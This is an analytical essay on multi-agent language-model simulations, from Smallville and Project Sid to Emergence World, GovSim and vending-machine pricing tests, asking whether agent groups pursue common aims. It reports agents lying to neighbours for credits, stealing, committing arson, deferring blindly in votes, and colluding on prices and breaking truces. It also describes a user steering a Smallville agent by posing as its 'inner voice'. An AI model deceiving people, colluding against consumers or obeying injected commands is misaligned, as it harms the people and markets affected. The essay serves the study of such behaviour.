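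A user of Smallville can easily give an agent such an ambition by speaking to it as its "inner voice", which makes the agent likely to treat the message as an order. When a user told John this way to run against Sam in the election, John decided to run and told his wife and son.

### Thirty villagers choose their work

In *Project Sid*, Altera researchers tested whether agents would divide work among themselves. Each group of 30 agents spent 20 minutes in one Minecraft village. All 30 had the same personality, the same memories of where to find the farmland, mine, pasture, forest and town hall, and the same community goal, which was "to survive with fellow players" and create an efficient village.

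Every five to ten seconds, the software gave the model this goal and a summary of what the other agents were doing, and asked for one subgoal toward the goal. The prompt ruled out becoming a builder and told the agent to keep its current subgoal unless it had none or had already achieved it. After the run, GPT-4o read each agent's subgoals in sets of five and named the role they suggested.

Farmers, miners, engineers, guards, explorers and blacksmiths appeared in Project Sid, and most agents kept their roles. Their actions generally matched those roles. Farmers gathered seeds, guards crafted fences, and the agents that GPT-4o labelled artists picked flowers. The agents were instructed to keep a subgoal, so some of this stability is unsurprising, but no prompt assigned the roles.

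The most informative comparison removed the social awareness module, the part of the software that lets an agent work out what the others intend. The agents then changed roles often and mostly chose the same ones. Ahn and colleagues measured the variety with entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p*ᵣ ln *p*ᵣ

where *p*ᵣ is the share of agents in role *r*. Thirty farmers would score 0, and 30 agents spread evenly over six roles would score ln 6, about 1.79. The villages with the module had clearly higher entropy than those without it. The variety therefore depended on information about the others.

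The same module affected how agents judged one another. In four-hour runs with 50 agents, each with its own personality, the researchers compared how likeable an agent's written traits made it with how much the others seemed to like it. Among agents with at least five acquaintances, one extra point of likeability raised the others' rating by 0.37 points when the social modules were on and by 0.16 when they were off.

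Ahn and colleagues then changed the community goal and kept everything else the same. Scouts and strategists appeared only in villages whose goal was a military society, and curators and collectors only in villages whose goal was an artistic one. The agents divided the work among themselves, but its purpose came from one line the researchers wrote.

### A tax cut in twenty minutes

In the tax experiment the researchers supplied the institutions as well. Each run had 25 agents, called constituents, living under a constitution that set a 20 per cent tax. At a signal every two minutes, they had 20 seconds to put that share of their belongings into a community chest. Three other agents were influencers. In one set of runs their personas opposed the tax, and one example persona held that 20 per cent was "incredibly high" and that 5 to 10 per cent would be better. In the other set the influencers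 favoured higher taxes, of at least 25 per cent in one example. Another agent, the election manager, ran the vote from a remote spot on the map.

In Project Sid, the software set the timetable for amending the constitution. Five minutes into the run, it collected the agents' opinions of it. At six minutes the election manager's model turned their comments into amendments, and at seven the constituents voted on them. At ten minutes every agent received the revised constitution, and five more rounds of tax collection followed.

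Before the tax rate changed, constituents paid about 20 per cent whichever influencers were present, though no police enforced the tax. In a run with influencers who opposed the tax, the agents voted for a rate of 5 to 10 per cent, and payments fell to 9 per cent. Influencers who wanted higher taxes pushed payments up. Ahn and colleagues ran each condition four times.

Project Sid also included two controls. In the first, votes could not change the constitution, and payments stayed the same. In the second, the agents lacked the modules for social awareness, goals and checking actions against reality. Payments rose after the vote under both kinds of influencer, so persuasion no longer determined whether they rose or fell.

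The 25 constituents did change their minds by talking, though talk alone did not lower their payments when the constitution was frozen. But the lower tax rate began as a preference in an influencer's persona, passed into the constituents' comments, became an amendment, and finally determined what agents put into the chest. The designers also arranged the vote, so no agent had to think of holding an election.

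Pettit argued that a group with a lasting purpose has to keep its decisions consistent with one another. In this experiment, consistency came partly from a prompt that instructed the model redrafting the constitution to make the changes logical and coherent. Consistency in the resulting law is therefore poor evidence that the 25 voters were reasoning as one body.

### Twenty priests

To study how religion spreads, Ahn and colleagues ran one simulation with 500 agents for two and a half hours. About 200 agents lived in six towns and the rest in the countryside. The software generated their personalities at random, except those of 20 priests in the town of Meadowbrook. The priests followed Pastafarianism, a parody religion whose god is the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Their personas described them as "determined to spread your faith" and good at relating it to other people's interests.

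The researchers counted an agent as a direct convert if it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it had said only "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both counts were still rising after two hours, and agents could hear the converts over a wider area as priests and converts travelled.

This measure records exposure to a vocabulary more reliably than belief. An agent that declined an invitation to join the Pastafarians would count as a direct convert if it named them. Agents could also move up the scale but never down, so the number of converts could not fall even if agents changed their minds. The result shows that agents spread the priests' words far beyond Meadowbrook, but not that they formed a congregation, for example by worshipping together or recruiting after the priests had gone.

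In the same run, agents in the town of Woodhaven often talked about ecological projects, while those in Clearwater preferred pranks. Nobody had assigned a topic to a town, and topics rose and fell in popularity at different times in different towns. Talking about planting trees falls short of a shared project to plant them. The topics look like local fashions that arose at least partly from conversation, though the agents' random personalities may also have differed between towns.

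### Applying the four checks

| | The party | The village roles | The tax vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Probably: guests meet at an agreed place and time | Yes: without information about the others, agents choose similar roles | Partly: talk sways opinions, but every agent receives the same tax rule |
| Source | The designers, through Isabella | The designers set the aim, and the agents divide the work | The designers, through the influencers and the voting procedure |
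| Group-level prediction | No clear gain over individual aims | Untested | No clear gain: payments follow the written rule |
| Correction | Isabella adjusts her plan, but there is no sign of a group effort | Untested | None seen when votes have no effect |

Park and colleagues did not run the town without Isabella's intention to hold the party, so the pattern entry for the party relies on a guess about what would have happened without it. Some agents might have gone to the café at five anyway, but the guess is fairly safe because it is hard to see why Maria would have asked Klaus to a party that nobody had planned. The same reasoning identifies Isabella's intention as the source, since without it the town would have run as before but the party would very likely have disappeared.

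It is less clear how much the instruction to spread the word matters. One paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that generative agents did not readily spread information or misinformation unless the researchers deliberately encouraged them to. If Isabella had an aim to invite as many people as possible, that aim would therefore be an important part of the seed.

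A later experiment comes close to testing prediction and correction. In *Infected Smallville*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the 25-agent town again with a newer model, GPT-4.1-mini. They made three pairs of runs, identical within each pair until bedtime on 13 February, when the agents in one run read a newspaper article about a dangerous outbreak of swine flu. An average of 7.33 agents besides Isabella visited the café during the party in the runs without the article, compared with 1.33 in the runs with it. In one of the runs with the article, the party went ahead with a single guest, and in the other two Isabella postponed it. An article about diabetes, which is not infectious, did not have this effect in the one run that included it.

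If the whole town had wanted a party, several agents might have tried to save it, perhaps by moving it outdoors or agreeing on another date. If Isabella wanted a party and the others merely liked the idea of going, we would expect most guests to stay at home and Isabella to change her plan. The second prediction fits better, but not conclusively, since a group that cared about its party might also postpone it during an epidemic. The runs ended on the evening of the 14th, so we can't tell whether the guests would have come on a new date. A better test would remove Isabella from the town on the morning of the party. If Maria, who had helped to decorate, opened the café and welcomed the guests, the party would no longer be only Isabella's plan.

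*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) replaces the agents of Smallville with a simple model that has no group aim, only two individual decisions: whether to tell others about the party and whether to attend. Depending on the assumed network of acquaintances, the model predicts that more or fewer agents would hear about the party than the 13 that Park and colleagues counted. The model is not a precise forecast, but it makes the figure of 13 unremarkable, since ordinary word of mouth could produce it.

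The village roles in Project Sid are the best candidate for group behaviour in either study. The agents divided the labour in response to one another, without any prompt specifying how. But each agent's prompt included the village's goal, so assuming one group goal or 30 individual goals leads to the same predictions. The change from an efficient village to a military one doesn't distinguish these explanations either, because the researchers changed all 30 prompts at once. They could have removed every farmer halfway through and watched whether miners and guards took over the fields as food ran short. Repeating this in a village without the social awareness module would have shown how much the response depended on agents knowing about one another.

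In the tax experiment, the frozen constitution kept the tax rate from changing, and agents whose influencers had turned them against the tax went on paying the old rate. A group determined to pay less might have withheld its goods, especially with no police to stop it. This is only weak evidence against a group goal, because the agents may not have realised that their votes had changed nothing. It does suggest that they followed the constitution they were given more closely than any policy they had formed together.

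### What the designers claimed

None of this refutes the main claims about Smallville. Park and colleagues set out to build agents whose behaviour people would find believable, and to see whether information, relationships and coordination would spread through a town. They state the party's origin in their abstract, and they caution in a footnote that verbs such as "going" are shorthand and do not imply genuine agency. The pilot for *The PIMMUR Principles* rated the study compliant on all six principles. In *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Park says that the team did not design anything "at a societal level", and describes the group's behaviour as a domino effect of believable individuals. His account of the party is fair and does not attribute a goal to the town.

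Isabella's party was still an achievement. Her plan reached twelve other agents through ordinary conversation, and five of them arrived on time, even though agents sometimes failed to recall whether there was a party. Human organisations constantly need many people to carry out one person's plan, and a group that could not do this would have little chance of pursuing a goal of its own.

*Project Sid* makes larger claims, presenting its results as steps towards an AI civilisation. One of its criteria for specialisation is that roles should emerge "without explicit direction or constraints". The shared village goal and the ban on building seem to conflict with that criterion. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their agents lack robust drives of their own, such as survival, curiosity and community. They add that models trained on existing human knowledge cannot show how a society would invent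 democracy or money from nothing.

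## Why did the five towns of Emergence World turn out so differently?

Akkil and colleagues started the five towns of Emergence World with the same ten roles, rules and tools, and changed only the language model behind the agents. In Project Sid, by contrast, the researchers mostly kept the model the same and changed the prompts or the software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran every agent in one town, Grok 4.1 Fast in another, Gemini 3 Flash in a third and GPT-5-mini in a fourth, while the fifth town mixed all four. Each town ran for up to 15 days. All ten agents in the Claude town survived without committing a recorded crime, while all ten in the Grok town were dead within about four days.

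### What every town started with

Agents in Emergence World have to work to stay alive. Their energy falls constantly, recharging it costs credits, and each agent starts with only three. Every few days the agents pitch their recent achievements to one another and vote on who deserves new credits. An agent that runs short can also beg or steal from a neighbour. Theft takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits. Agents can also punch a neighbour or set fire to a building, which shuts it for four hours.

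The designers gave agents an incentive to be violent but also warned them against it. Each agent has an influence score, and the prompt lists ways to raise it: winning votes at the town hall, writing good blog posts, or asserting "social dominance" through acts that include punching. The same passage states that violence is criminal. The theft and arson tools have similar warnings in their descriptions, but the software carries out the act if an agent chooses it. Akkil and colleagues explain that they wanted to create genuine moral dilemmas.

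The towns also inherited a constitution of five articles. A proposal needs approval from 70 per cent of agents, and the proposer counts towards that share. Agents have a duty to vote and should use independent judgement. The constitution treats stagnation as a breach of the social contract and accepts claims of progress only with evidence that others can verify. The last two articles hold agents accountable even if they rename or redefine themselves, and promise them credits for contributing to the city.

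Some roles besides the Conflict Mediator were likely to cause trouble whichever model played them. The Intel Specialist is told to take what it can and trade in secrets, the Behavior Analyst to run trust tests on the other agents, and the Resource Strategist to push for taxes and penalties until doing nothing becomes expensive. But no prompt sets a goal for the town. In their post announcing the study, Akkil and colleagues write that the agents had goals tied to their roles but the environment as a whole had none. So if a town pursued a goal together, the designers had not assigned it to the whole town.

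### Scoring a society

Akkil and colleagues score the towns on eleven indicators. The population indicator counts the agents alive at the end and any that the town added by vote. The crime indicator counts only successful punches, thefts and fires. The voting indicator is the share of votes cast in favour. The researchers regard 55 to 85 per cent as healthy, less as gridlock and more as rubber-stamping, though they don't derive these limits from anything. Another indicator counts new articles in the constitution, but doesn't measure whether anyone obeys them.

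Lies need a separate indicator because agents tell them in ordinary speech, which leaves no record of a criminal tool being used. A language model searched all 70,489 logged actions for deception, and the researchers then checked each suspected lie against the record of credits, votes and actions. In a typical confirmed case, an agent tells its neighbours that it has no credits left and will shut down unless someone sends one, although the ledger shows that it has credits to spend.

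The remaining indicators cover how many buildings and tools at least three agents used, how much the agents published, which relationships they declared, how credits were spread and circulated, and how many new tools the town created. For the variety of relationships, for example, the researchers use a standard index of diversity:

*D* = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

where *p*ᵢ is the share of relationships of type *i*, such as "rival" or "best friend". If every relationship had the same label, *D* would be 0. The Claude agents used only five of the 20 available labels and scored 0.65, whereas the mixed town used 12 and scored 0.81.

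| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Voting | New articles | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | Between 55% and 85% in favour | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most votes, only about 55% in favour | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes | 0 | 0 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | Few proposals before the town died out | 0 | 4 |

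Each row describes one run. Akkil and colleagues ran every set-up several times and report that the broad outcome was the same each time, but they publish detailed figures only for a run they consider representative. Readers can't tell whether another Gemini town would have had 600 crimes or 900. Some figures also disagree. The 352 crimes in the mixed town come from the company's post, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper also attributes 56 fires to the agent Flora in one passage and 28 in another.

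The 18 lies in the Claude town are less dramatic than they look, because the same lie told to five neighbours counts as five. Still, that town had no crime and the most confirmed deception, so the ranking of the towns depends on which indicator is used.

### Small differences that grew

Violence began in the Grok town a few hours into the run, when its Intel Specialist, Blackbox, punched the Conflict Mediator, Anchor, who punched back within the same minute. About an hour later Flora, the Resource Strategist, threatened Anchor and then stole Anchor's credits. Five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day, and the punches, threats and thefts continued until the town died out. Because the fighting began on the first evening, the researchers' explanation relayed in Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) can't apply to this town.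 They said the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities.

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, and by the second they had approved every proposal submitted. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes and cast no votes, but they also neglected the actions that would have kept them alive, and all ten died within seven days. The Gemini agents all survived, talked at length about elaborate stories that had no basis in the town's records, and committed crimes at a steady rate until the end.

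The model is the obvious explanation for these contrasts, since it was the only thing that differed by design. But a model's habits matter more when every neighbour shares them. An agent that hits back does limited damage among agents that walk away, but it can start a feud among nine others that also hit back. Akkil says in Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. This contagion would help explain why the towns had separated clearly within a week.

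The company's post goes further and argues that agent societies have tipping points, at which coordination either emerges fully or collapses instantly. The blog alphai.cz (2026) similarly describes the Grok town as sliding into an avalanche. The Gemini town doesn't fit that pattern, because its crimes rose in nearly a straight line for 15 days and nobody died. The mixed town doesn't fit it well either, because three agents were still alive, voting and publishing at the end.

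### The same model among strangers

The mixed town had three Gemini, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini agents. Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model broke the rules in this town with how often it did so among copies of itself.

| Model | Violations per 100 actions in its own town | Violations per 100 actions in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 4.6 | 0.4 |
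| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Claude | 0 | 0.04 |

Grok's violation rate fell by about 90%. The paper attributes this to restraint by a "low-violation majority", but it also says that the Claude agents in the same town lived with a "high-violation majority". The counts for individual agents support the first description. Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 216 of the 237 violations, and the other eight agents committed 21.

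The agents' roles may also have contributed to the drop. Anchor and Flora were in the middle of the early fighting in the Grok town, but in the mixed town Gemini ran both of those roles and Grok ran Blackbox, Genome and Anvil. Comparing those three agents with their counterparts in the Grok town would separate the effect of the neighbours from that of the roles, but Akkil and colleagues compare them with all ten Grok agents. They do show that role alone doesn't determine how often an agent breaks the rules. Kade, the Risk Researcher, broke the rules in 3.6 per cent of its actions when Grok ran it in the Grok town, and in 0.07 per cent when Claude ran it in the mixed town.

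Kade is also the main evidence that a well-behaved model behaves worse among badly behaved agents. In the Claude town, Kade took 1,826 actions without a violation. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the public library twice. On the tenth day Kade threatened Flora, listing the fires, and then stole from it twice. These three acts, out of 4,122, are the only violations by either Claude agent.

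Kade's three violations are weak evidence that the mixed town changed its behaviour. Kade took about 69 per cent of its actions there and the rest in the Claude town, so if it had been equally likely to break rules in both, the chance that all three violations would fall in the mixed town would be 0.69³, or about one in three. Kade's threat is better evidence, because in it Kade cites Flora's fires as the grievance. This still looks more like retaliation than like learning a new norm, since Kade had no arsonist to retaliate against in the Claude town and nothing in the account suggests that it began to steal from anyone else. The company's post nevertheless describes Claude agents as having adopted coercive tactics, and suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers.

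Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. The paper suggests that the behaviour had saturated or that the agents had begun to restrain themselves. But the company's post dates the plateau to the time when seven of the ten agents died, so a simpler explanation is that few agents were left to commit crimes.

### Waiting for Lux

As the mixed town lost agents, some of the others tried to replace them. Earlier drafts of a plan to recruit new agents had failed or lapsed, but the town hall eventually recorded one, titled "The Seventh Node: Lux v1.07 (Metabolic Auditor)", as implemented. The survivors spent several days preparing, passing a welcome protocol for Lux and an act on restoring the town's founding history and archives. Kade and Lovely, the two Claude agents, published a letter telling the newcomer that its arrival would change everything. Lux never arrived, and the logs contain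 no call to the tool that creates an agent.

This is the best candidate for a collective project in the five towns, and the pattern of behaviour fits one well. Nobody ran the survivors separately for comparison, but agents without contact are very unlikely to have prepared for the same imaginary resident. It is less clear how many of them took part. Both agents who wrote the letter ran on Claude, and the paper doesn't describe what the other survivors contributed. If only three agents were alive at the vote, all three must have supported it, since two out of three is less than the required 70 per cent.

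The wish for a new member probably arose from what happened in the town, which makes its source more interesting than that of the aims in Smallville or Project Sid. The platform lets any town create agents by vote, but no role mentions recruiting anyone. The Claude and Gemini towns, which had the same option and no deaths, filed no proposals whose main purpose was to add members. The letter also gives a reason that concerns the group, which is that Lux would improve the town's Byzantine fault tolerance. This is a computing term for a group's ability to reach agreement when some members fail or lie. Under the usual assumptions, a group needs at least four members to tolerate one such member. The form of the preparations, however, owes much to Lovely's role as Community Anchor, whose instructions to build rituals and traditions and to preserve shared history closely match a welcome protocol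 and an archive act.

The prompt lists the town's residents every turn, so the survivors could see that Lux was missing. If they wanted another member as a group, we would expect them to ask the administrator what had gone wrong or submit the proposal again. If each was only playing its role, we would expect them to keep writing protocols and letters whether or not anyone came. The reported behaviour fits the second case better, but the test is inconclusive because the town hall had marked the proposal as implemented, which gave the agents reason to believe that Lux was on the way.

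The project fails on correction, at least on the published account. The group faced a real obstacle, and Akkil and colleagues report days of preparation but no attempt to get round it. An experimenter could test this by telling the survivors plainly that the software had failed to create Lux. If they then filed a new proposal, even with Lovely removed from the town, the case for a collective goal would be much stronger.

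The paper's discussion of population treats the preparations as a serious attempt to replenish the town. Its audit of lies counts a claim about Lux as misinformation because Lux didn't exist. But the paper defines misinformation as spreading claims known to be false, and an agent that relied on the town hall's record may not have known this one was false.

Akkil and colleagues also find a "self-organized" research programme in the same town. On day 12, Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 logged actions, with four predictions to be scored later. It cited four earlier papers by residents, one of them Kade's. One citation is weak evidence of a joint programme. The prompt also calls scientific exploration the town's "richest calling", so each agent had a reason to do research without the other. Lovely worked alone on a monument to dead agents, which took 47 separate brick-laying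 actions.

### Why did the Claude agents vote yes?

Of the town's 332 votes over 15 days, 98 per cent were in favour, so only about seven went against a proposal. Angelo's *Fortune* article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026) reports all 332 as votes in favour. The paper places the town in its rubber-stamp band but interprets the large number of votes as a sign of active engagement, while the company's post says that meaningful dissent was largely absent.

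The voting procedure explains a little of this. A proposal passed as soon as six agents had joined the proposer, so up to three agents never had to vote on it. The 332 votes average 5.7 per proposal, just under that minimum. If agents with doubts tended to vote late, their votes were left out of the tally. But the procedure can't explain everything, because the same rule applied in the Gemini town, where agents disagreed much more.

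The 98 per cent may not mean that the agents shared a purpose and were building a society together. They did keep legislating for two weeks, and at least one law had consequences. After adopting a standard that public claims must be testable, some agents deliberately spread false claims to see how the others would react, and announced these as experiments. But the ideas behind the laws were already in the prompts. Flora proposed the "Inaction Tax", which nearly restates its role. Anchor's testability standard resembles the constitution's demand for verifiable evidence, and an article on wagers suits Kade, whose job is to gamble. The agents also did little with their 32 articles beyond citing them. They created only one new tool, which they used six times, and some of them lied to their neighbours to get credits.

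Another reading is that ten copies of one model had the same opinions, so each would have approved the proposals even if asked alone. The mixed town supports this, since it had the same roles but approved only about 55 per cent of proposals. Being copies isn't enough, though, because ten copies of Gemini agreed far less often. The agreement must come from something particular to Claude, such as its view of what makes a good law or a habit of saying yes.

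The third possibility is that the agents approved proposals out of habit, just because somebody had made them. Park and colleagues suspected the same of their agents in Smallville, who were too ready to accept suggestions. The Claude agents rarely voted against proposals, even though their prompt told them not to vote for everything and Anchor's role was to force the issue whenever others agreed too easily. Even if every vote against a proposal was Anchor's, it opposed only about seven of 58. The agents were already approving measures almost unanimously on the first day, before they had much time to form a shared purpose, so loyalty to one is a less likely reason for them to set aside their personas.

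According to 华尔街见闻's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a Chinese report that relays Bloomberg, the company's later experiment, *Emergence World 2*, ran seven towns for 16 days and exposed them to phishing attacks and false information. In one scenario, the agents took deference so far that they accepted a false claim from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" a resident. The report doesn't say which model the agents ran on.

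Deference seems the most likely explanation of the Claude votes, with similar opinions a close second. A few planted proposals would help distinguish them. If the agents passed a tax on inaction one day and its repeal the next, they would be deferring to whoever spoke last. If they rejected the repeal, and each would also have rejected it when asked alone, they would merely share opinions. The votes would begin to suggest a purpose of the town's own only if the agents defended the tax as a group although several would have dropped it when asked alone. An easier check is to see in the released logs how Kade and Lovely voted in the mixed town. Agents that approve everything out of deference should have approved Flora's proposals there too.

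### A town as the unit of safety

A fair objection to the study is that its designers built the conditions for crime and begging into the world. Without an arson tool there would have been no arson, and without the warning that agents die at zero energy there might have been less begging and theft. This is a good reason not to treat the 683 crimes as a forecast of what Gemini agents would do in an office. The objection is weaker against the comparison between towns, because all five had the same tools and warnings.

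Akkil and colleagues list several limits. They make no statistical claims about which model is best, and they call their observations illustrations rather than causal findings. All the towns had ten agents in the same roles. The researchers used cheaper versions of the models to limit the cost of long runs, so the companies' most capable models might behave differently. They also measured "crime" and "governance" only through what the platform's tools and votes can record.

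The paper's main conclusion is that testing one model on its own can't certify a system of many interacting agents as safe. It cites proofs that training and filtering cannot guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do something harmful, and adds evidence from the mixed town that a model's behaviour depends on its neighbours. It proposes testing realistic mixtures of agents in realistic surroundings, and protecting the system in several layers: the model's training, the tools it can use, the rules of the population and monitoring from outside. It puts particular weight on tools, because a prompt that forbids arson works only if the model complies, whereas software that blocks the tool call prevents the fire even if the model tries to start one.

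There is little evidence of normative drift in Claude, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Grok's much larger change also supports the argument, whether neighbours or roles caused it, because both are part of the system and not of the model. The argument also doesn't require a town to have a goal. The feuding Grok agents could destroy their town without any of them, or the town as a whole, aiming to do so.

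## Do agents that trade and share resources pursue a common aim?

A group can reach a good or bad outcome that none of its members aims at. Fishermen may avoid overfishing a lake because each wants to fish there next year, and shopkeepers may keep prices high because each fears a price war.

An outcome of trading or sharing is stable if no member expects to gain by departing from it, given how the others would react. A group pursues an outcome if it acts as a group to bring it about. Stable and pursued outcomes look alike until maintaining one requires a member to give up more than it can ever get back. A self-interested member would then stop contributing, whereas a member acting on a group aim would continue. The agents in the experiments below had individual aims or no stated aim, so a common aim would have had to come from something other than their stated aims.

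### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, the software makes the catches public, and the agents talk. If at least 5 tons remain, the stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. Otherwise it never recovers. From a full lake the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, without shrinking next month's stock. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

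All five agents had the same instructions, which Piatti and colleagues worded to favour neither cooperation nor greed, and each agent's reward was its own catch. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the design as a balance between individual goals and "the collective goal of sustainability". But the researchers use that collective goal to judge the outcome, and the agents can meet it without sharing it. If the other four each keep to 10 tons a month, a selfish agent catches 120 tons in a year by doing the same, but only 60 tons if it takes all the remaining fish at once and ends the fishing for everybody.

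Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, and eight of the 13 models in their main results never made the resource last the full 12 months. Several emptied it in the first month, which left each agent with 20 tons. GPT-4o did best, with eight successful runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus with seven, GPT-4-turbo with six, Qwen-110B with three and GPT-4 with one.

When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four models that succeeded most often, the agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more. In most conversations the agents had settled on a limit at or below the sustainable level. This is good evidence of coordination but not of a common aim, because five selfish agents who understood how the resource worked would want the same limit.

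Piatti and colleagues also tested a prompt based on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, the resource lasted four months longer and each agent's total catch rose by 29 units. The sentence gave agents a forecast and a threshold that the software had already calculated, without appealing to the good of the group, so its success suggests that the agents had failed mainly through poor foresight. Separate tests support this explanation. When models chose a harvest without any group discussion, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time, and a model's score on this test explained 92 per cent of the variation in how long its groups survived.

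The closest test of whether agents correct one another came when a newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents that had fished together for three months. The newcomer was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the welfare of the others. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one of the better runs, the newcomer took a large catch at first and cut back after the others talked to it. The four defended their limit, but each had a selfish reason to do so, because the newcomer's fishing reduced what they could catch later.

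A more telling experiment would be to tell one fisherman privately that it must leave the lake for good next month. An agent that cares only about its own catch would take as much as it could. If it still kept to 10 tons, although the same model overfished when it had no group to answer to, the group's limit would explain restraint that self-interest could not.

Researchers have since reused GovSim with newer models. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs it with GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, in teams of three and five, to study how relationships among agents affect cooperation. *Theory of Scene* (2026) instructs each agent to maximise its own long-run harvest and removes both the discussions and the universalisation sentence. Agents can then respond only to one another's past catches, so this version is a useful baseline for measuring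 the effect of discussion. Larger models did better in 2024, so the old survival rates probably understate what current models can do. But a higher survival rate alone would not be evidence of a group aim, because better foresight would also produce it.

In GovSim, every agent has the same role and the same right to the resource, so a far-sighted agent's interest nearly coincides with the group's. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces SovSim, which gives one agent the right to seize everything left in the pool. That agent can gain at the group's expense, so its restraint could better distinguish a common aim from self-interest.

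### Two sellers and a price war

In the lake, restraint benefits the agents and also looks like good citizenship. Restraint among sellers is less attractive because their customers pay higher prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents sold competing products for 300 periods. Each agent's "TOP PRIORITY" was its user's long-run profit. After every period, it saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not exchange messages, and neither knew that its competitor was a program.

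Each unit cost 1 to make. Two sellers who considered only the current period would each charge about 1.47, while one owner of both firms would charge 1.92. The agents consistently charged more than 1.47. Their prices were higher, sometimes above 1.92, when the prompt included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and lower when it included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales.

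The demand formula that Fish and colleagues used helps explain why a high price can last. Suppose sellers A and B both charge 1.92, and A considers cutting its price to 1.66, which would be its most profitable price if B stayed at 1.92. The table gives each seller's profit for one period.

| Prices | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.75 | 33.75 |
| A cuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.92 | about 41 | about 20 |
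| Price war: both charge 1.47 | 22.29 | 22.29 |
| A returns to 1.92, B stays at 1.47 | about 12 | about 37 |

By undercutting, A gains about 7 in one period. If B then drops to 1.47, A can do no better than 1.47 itself, and earns about 11 less in every period of the price war than it did at the start. Even one period of war costs more than the cut brought in. How much this deters A depends on how much it cares about the future. Let δ be the value that A places on a unit of profit in the next period, compared with one unit now. If a price war, once started, would never end, A does best to keep its price high whenever

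33.75/(1 − δ) ≥ 41 + 22.29δ/(1 − δ)

which holds if δ is at least about 0.39. B's threat is also believable, because 1.47 is B's most profitable price once it expects A to charge 1.47. Nothing in this reasoning mentions what A and B want together. Each could wish the other bankrupt, and the high price would still hold.

Fish and colleagues found signs of this mechanism. When agents wrote about price wars in their plans, they nearly always wanted to avoid one. The researchers reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised prices by about 0.04, while sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The agents also followed each other's prices, but weakly. With the prompt that led to the highest prices, a 10-cent cut by one seller was associated with a cut of about one cent by the other in the next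 period. That is much milder than the retaliation in the example, so fear of a price war probably explains only part of the high prices. Prices above 1.92 need another explanation, because the sellers earn less at those prices than at 1.92, both together and separately.

The result also holds for a newer model. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and found an average price of 1.79 and an average profit of 27.19, both roughly halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), sellers of several goods divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues call such results autonomous algorithmic collusion, meaning that learning algorithms reach prices above the competitive level without human design. This definition doesn't require the agents to have an agreement or a common aim.

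A seller that takes a loss to restore the agreed price would be stronger evidence of a genuine cartel aim if it could not recover that loss. A selfish seller might also accept a loss that it expects to recover. In the last row of the table, if A is the first to go back to 1.92 after a price war, it gives up about 10 in that period, but if B follows, A earns 11 more in every later period. Suppose instead that three sellers have agreed on a price and one of them undercuts it. A second seller, which knows that it must leave the market next month, sells at a loss until the undercutter returns to the agreed price. Because only the two remaining sellers benefit, self-interest doesn't predict this, but an aim that belongs to the cartel does.

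### Cartels with email

Sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment could communicate only through prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, sellers can write to each other. Models run competing vending machines at the same location, each trying to finish with as much money as possible. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year and exchanged emails under pseudonyms.

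These agents made explicit agreements. According to Reece (2026), a blogger summarising a TechCrunch report, the models were all paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller on the street. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, across all runs, Opus 5 proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices and broke 11 truces, while GPT broke two and Kimi one.

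Some models form cartels more readily than others. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less than its predecessors. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to initiate price collusion in the Arena, and it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

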